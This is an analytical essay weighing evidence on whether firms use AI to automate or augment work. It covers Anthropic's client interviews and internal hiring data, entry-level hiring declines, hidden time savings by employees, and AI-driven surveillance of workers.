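The wording also affects whether a change counts as augmentation. Suppose a law office with ten clerks adopts AI and doesn't replace one who leaves. The manager can truthfully report that AI supplements the remaining nine clerks' work and that the office has dismissed no one, even though demand for clerks has fallen by 10% under the demand test.

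In Bonney and colleagues' statistical comparison, firms that used AI more broadly performed better. Employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into business functions and invested in their operations to support it. Once the researchers accounted for those deeper changes, employment did not fall where workers used AI for some of their tasks. Thorough adoption therefore looks more like labor saving than occasional help with tasks does, although these are correlations and a struggling firm may adopt AI to cut staff.

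A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that employment at firms that adopted enterprise AI grew by 10% over the next two years, driven by those that spent the most on AI per employee. But growing firms can afford more software, so their growth may explain the spending. The two findings also describe different groups of firms. SIEPR adds that some layoffs that companies blame on AI appear to have other motives, such as freeing cash to invest in AI or undoing excessive hiring during the pandemic. Layoffs that free cash for AI are still caused by AI, but not because it has taken over the work.

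None of this is evidence about efficiency, because a survey of whether AI replaced a task can't show whether the replacement saved 2% or 90% of the cost, or what the worker did next.

### What 58 companies got from AI

Interviews can show more about why firms use AI. *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews that Anthropic conducted at 58 client companies, including law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers and trucking companies. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, breaks down the uses that had a clear benefit. In 55% of them the company produced more, and in 19% it cut costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more time off.

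These figures don't fit well with the view that managers see AI mainly as a way to cut the wage bill. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, and the other half improved products or created new ones. Half of 55% is about 27%, so better or new products were a more common benefit than lower costs. Brynjolfsson expects this kind of value from augmentation.

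Higher output doesn't imply augmentation, however. In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, though only two described laying off someone whose position they had eliminated. Usually the company planned to grow without the extra people it would once have hired, but in about a third of cases it didn't replace people who resigned. One company had an AI agent check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. It dismissed nobody and can now approve more documents. An interviewer might reasonably record this as a use that raised output, but it is automation by the task test because software does most of the new reviewing.

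The people who lost out in such cases were mostly outside the company. Huxiu reports that nine companies cut outsourced work, such as software development, customer service and legal services, and Faisal notes that contractors abroad were particularly affected. Losses to these contractors, and to job applicants who were never interviewed, do not appear in a company's accounts or in its answers to researchers. They reduce the social return only if the people affected end up in worse jobs or none, and the interviews with companies can't show whether they do.

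Companies also treated training differently. One decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could now query its databases with AI. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to doubt in the results by writing and defending such queries. A law firm instead had junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together so that the juniors would develop judgment. The first company saves a salary now but may later have to hire analysts trained elsewhere. This is the study's clearest sign that the private return can exceed the social one, but it is a single case, and the executives might manage well without analysts.

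Anthropic chose the companies from among its customers for variety, so the sample excludes any that tried Claude and gave up on it. A finding that AI raises output and rarely puts anyone out of work also helps Anthropic sell to managers without alarming their staff. The hiring result is more credible because it is awkward for Anthropic and matches the payroll evidence of a slowdown in entry-level jobs. Neely treats the study as "a signal rather than a census", which seems right. It shows a shift away from hiring, mostly in companies whose stated aim was to produce more, but it can't show whether that shift is wasteful.

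### Anthropic's own workforce

Wilmers and colleagues studied their employer in more detail, using hiring records, output measures, logs and 17 interviews. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the company also tripled in size in a year.

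Suppose Anthropic made 100 technical hires in the earlier period and 300 in the later one. It would have hired 27 juniors each time (27% of 100, and 9% of 300). The later figure would be 54 lower than if the junior share of hires had stayed at 27%. If the technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors on it would have doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 employees at the start. These figures are rough, since the technical teams may not have grown at the same rate as the rest of the company.

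In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had cut hiring because they used AI. This is good evidence that AI lowered demand for some workers, though the managers were describing their own decisions and Anthropic has an unusually strong reason to credit its product.

Other results look like augmentation. Engineers' code contributions per person reportedly rose fivefold in six months. More code does not necessarily mean more value, though, and people have had to spend more time coordinating. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they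 did with Claude's help, so Claude took no tasks from people in that share of the work. The other 73% could be automation or augmentation, depending on who benefited from the time saved.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing because Anthropic was about to list on the stock market. A report that agents now do much of the work makes the product look powerful to investors, even if it is bad news for graduates. This objection applies less to the basic counts, such as the share of juniors among new hires, than to the explanation for them.

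If there is an inefficiency here, it is probably in training. A company that grows quickly by hiring people with several years' experience relies on other employers to have trained them. Anthropic can do this because it pays well and is small compared with the labor market, but companies could not all do it at once. Wilmers and colleagues propose that technology employers give workers shares in the business, and doubt that AI adoption can be pro-worker otherwise. Shares would spread the gains among a company's existing employees but would not help the junior programmers it did not hire.

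Anthropic's own records show the company shifting away from juniors while hiring many more people overall. They don't measure what society loses when the juniors it doesn't hire start their careers later or elsewhere.

### Who gets the time that AI saves?

Relations between managers and workers can affect which uses of AI a company finds out about. An executive in the interviews discovered that employees were reluctant to say AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. Because so few uses of AI gave employees more free time, they had good reason to keep quiet.

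Suppose one employee in a team of 50 finds a way to do her work in 30 hours a week instead of 40. If she tells her manager, she gets ten more hours of work, so she says nothing, and her 49 colleagues never learn the method. If all 50 used it and the company let each of them keep two of the ten saved hours as free time, the company would still gain 400 hours of work a week (8 × 50). But she would have to trust the company to keep that promise, which it could break next year.

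Augmentation can fall short of its potential when employees hide the time AI saves them. This affects automation less, because a manager who buys software to replace a process doesn't need employees to disclose anything. The evidence that employees hide saved time is a handful of anecdotes, and nobody has estimated how many hours they hide. A company that never learns about the saved time may still benefit if it leads the employee to stay longer in the job.

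Managers can also use AI to press workers harder. Huxiu describes supervisors who used AI-generated reports of workload and error rates to question employees about drops in efficiency. Acemoglu and colleagues consider surveillance worse than automation, and count hundreds of AI systems designed for it. One, used by the call center company Teleperformance in Colombia, analyzed video from cameras in employees' homes and sent managers screenshots of people eating at their desks or looking at their phones. Some monitoring is useful, but a firm that can enforce effort by camera has less need to encourage it with good pay, so part of its gain is money that workers would otherwise have received.

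Surveillance neither does the worker's task nor helps her do it, so a full test of underinvestment would need to treat it as a third category, alongside automation and augmentation. The private return on surveillance could exceed the social return by more than it does for automation. The Anthropic interview evidence doesn't separate companies by whether they have a union, so it can't be used to test the idea that conflict with unions encourages automation.

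#### Does augmentation pay more in the long run?

In *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer claim that companies that automate are often making a mistake even by their own standards. They expect automation to look better at first, because it saves money immediately while augmentation needs more investment. Later, they argue, results depend on how employees feel about their work, whether they make real use of the new tools, and whether the best people stay. They expect augmentation to do better on all three. The summary published by Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre supports these claims with reasoning about behavior and gives no data.

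The reasoning is plausible, and the employees who hid their ten hours illustrate it reasonably well. Interviewees in *Working with AI* also thought the most valuable uses reorganized people's jobs, for example by letting one person handle a whole process or moving staff to work the models couldn't do, such as reviewing code and making strategic decisions. But reorganization can also reduce how many people a company needs, and nobody checked the interviewees' estimates of value against profits.

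If the claim is true, the problem is different from the one Gans asks economists to identify. A company that loses its best staff by automating bears much of the loss itself, so it has a reason to change course, and competitors who chose better should gradually take its customers. Governments would have less reason to intervene than if the harm fell on outsiders. The claim would support intervention mainly if managers were too focused on the short term to learn from their mistakes, or if companies destroyed skills that took a generation to rebuild.

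The link Bonney and colleagues found between performance and broad use of AI doesn't show whether firms invest too little in augmentation, because a company can use AI broadly to automate or to augment. A proper comparison would follow similar companies for several years after they chose different strategies, and would account for how profitable they were beforehand. Profitable companies can wait longer for returns, so if they choose augmentation more often, companies that augment will look better even if the strategy contributed nothing. Companies with many branches could avoid this problem by choosing at random which branches automate a task and which redesign the job around it, then comparing profits, pay and staff turnover three years later.
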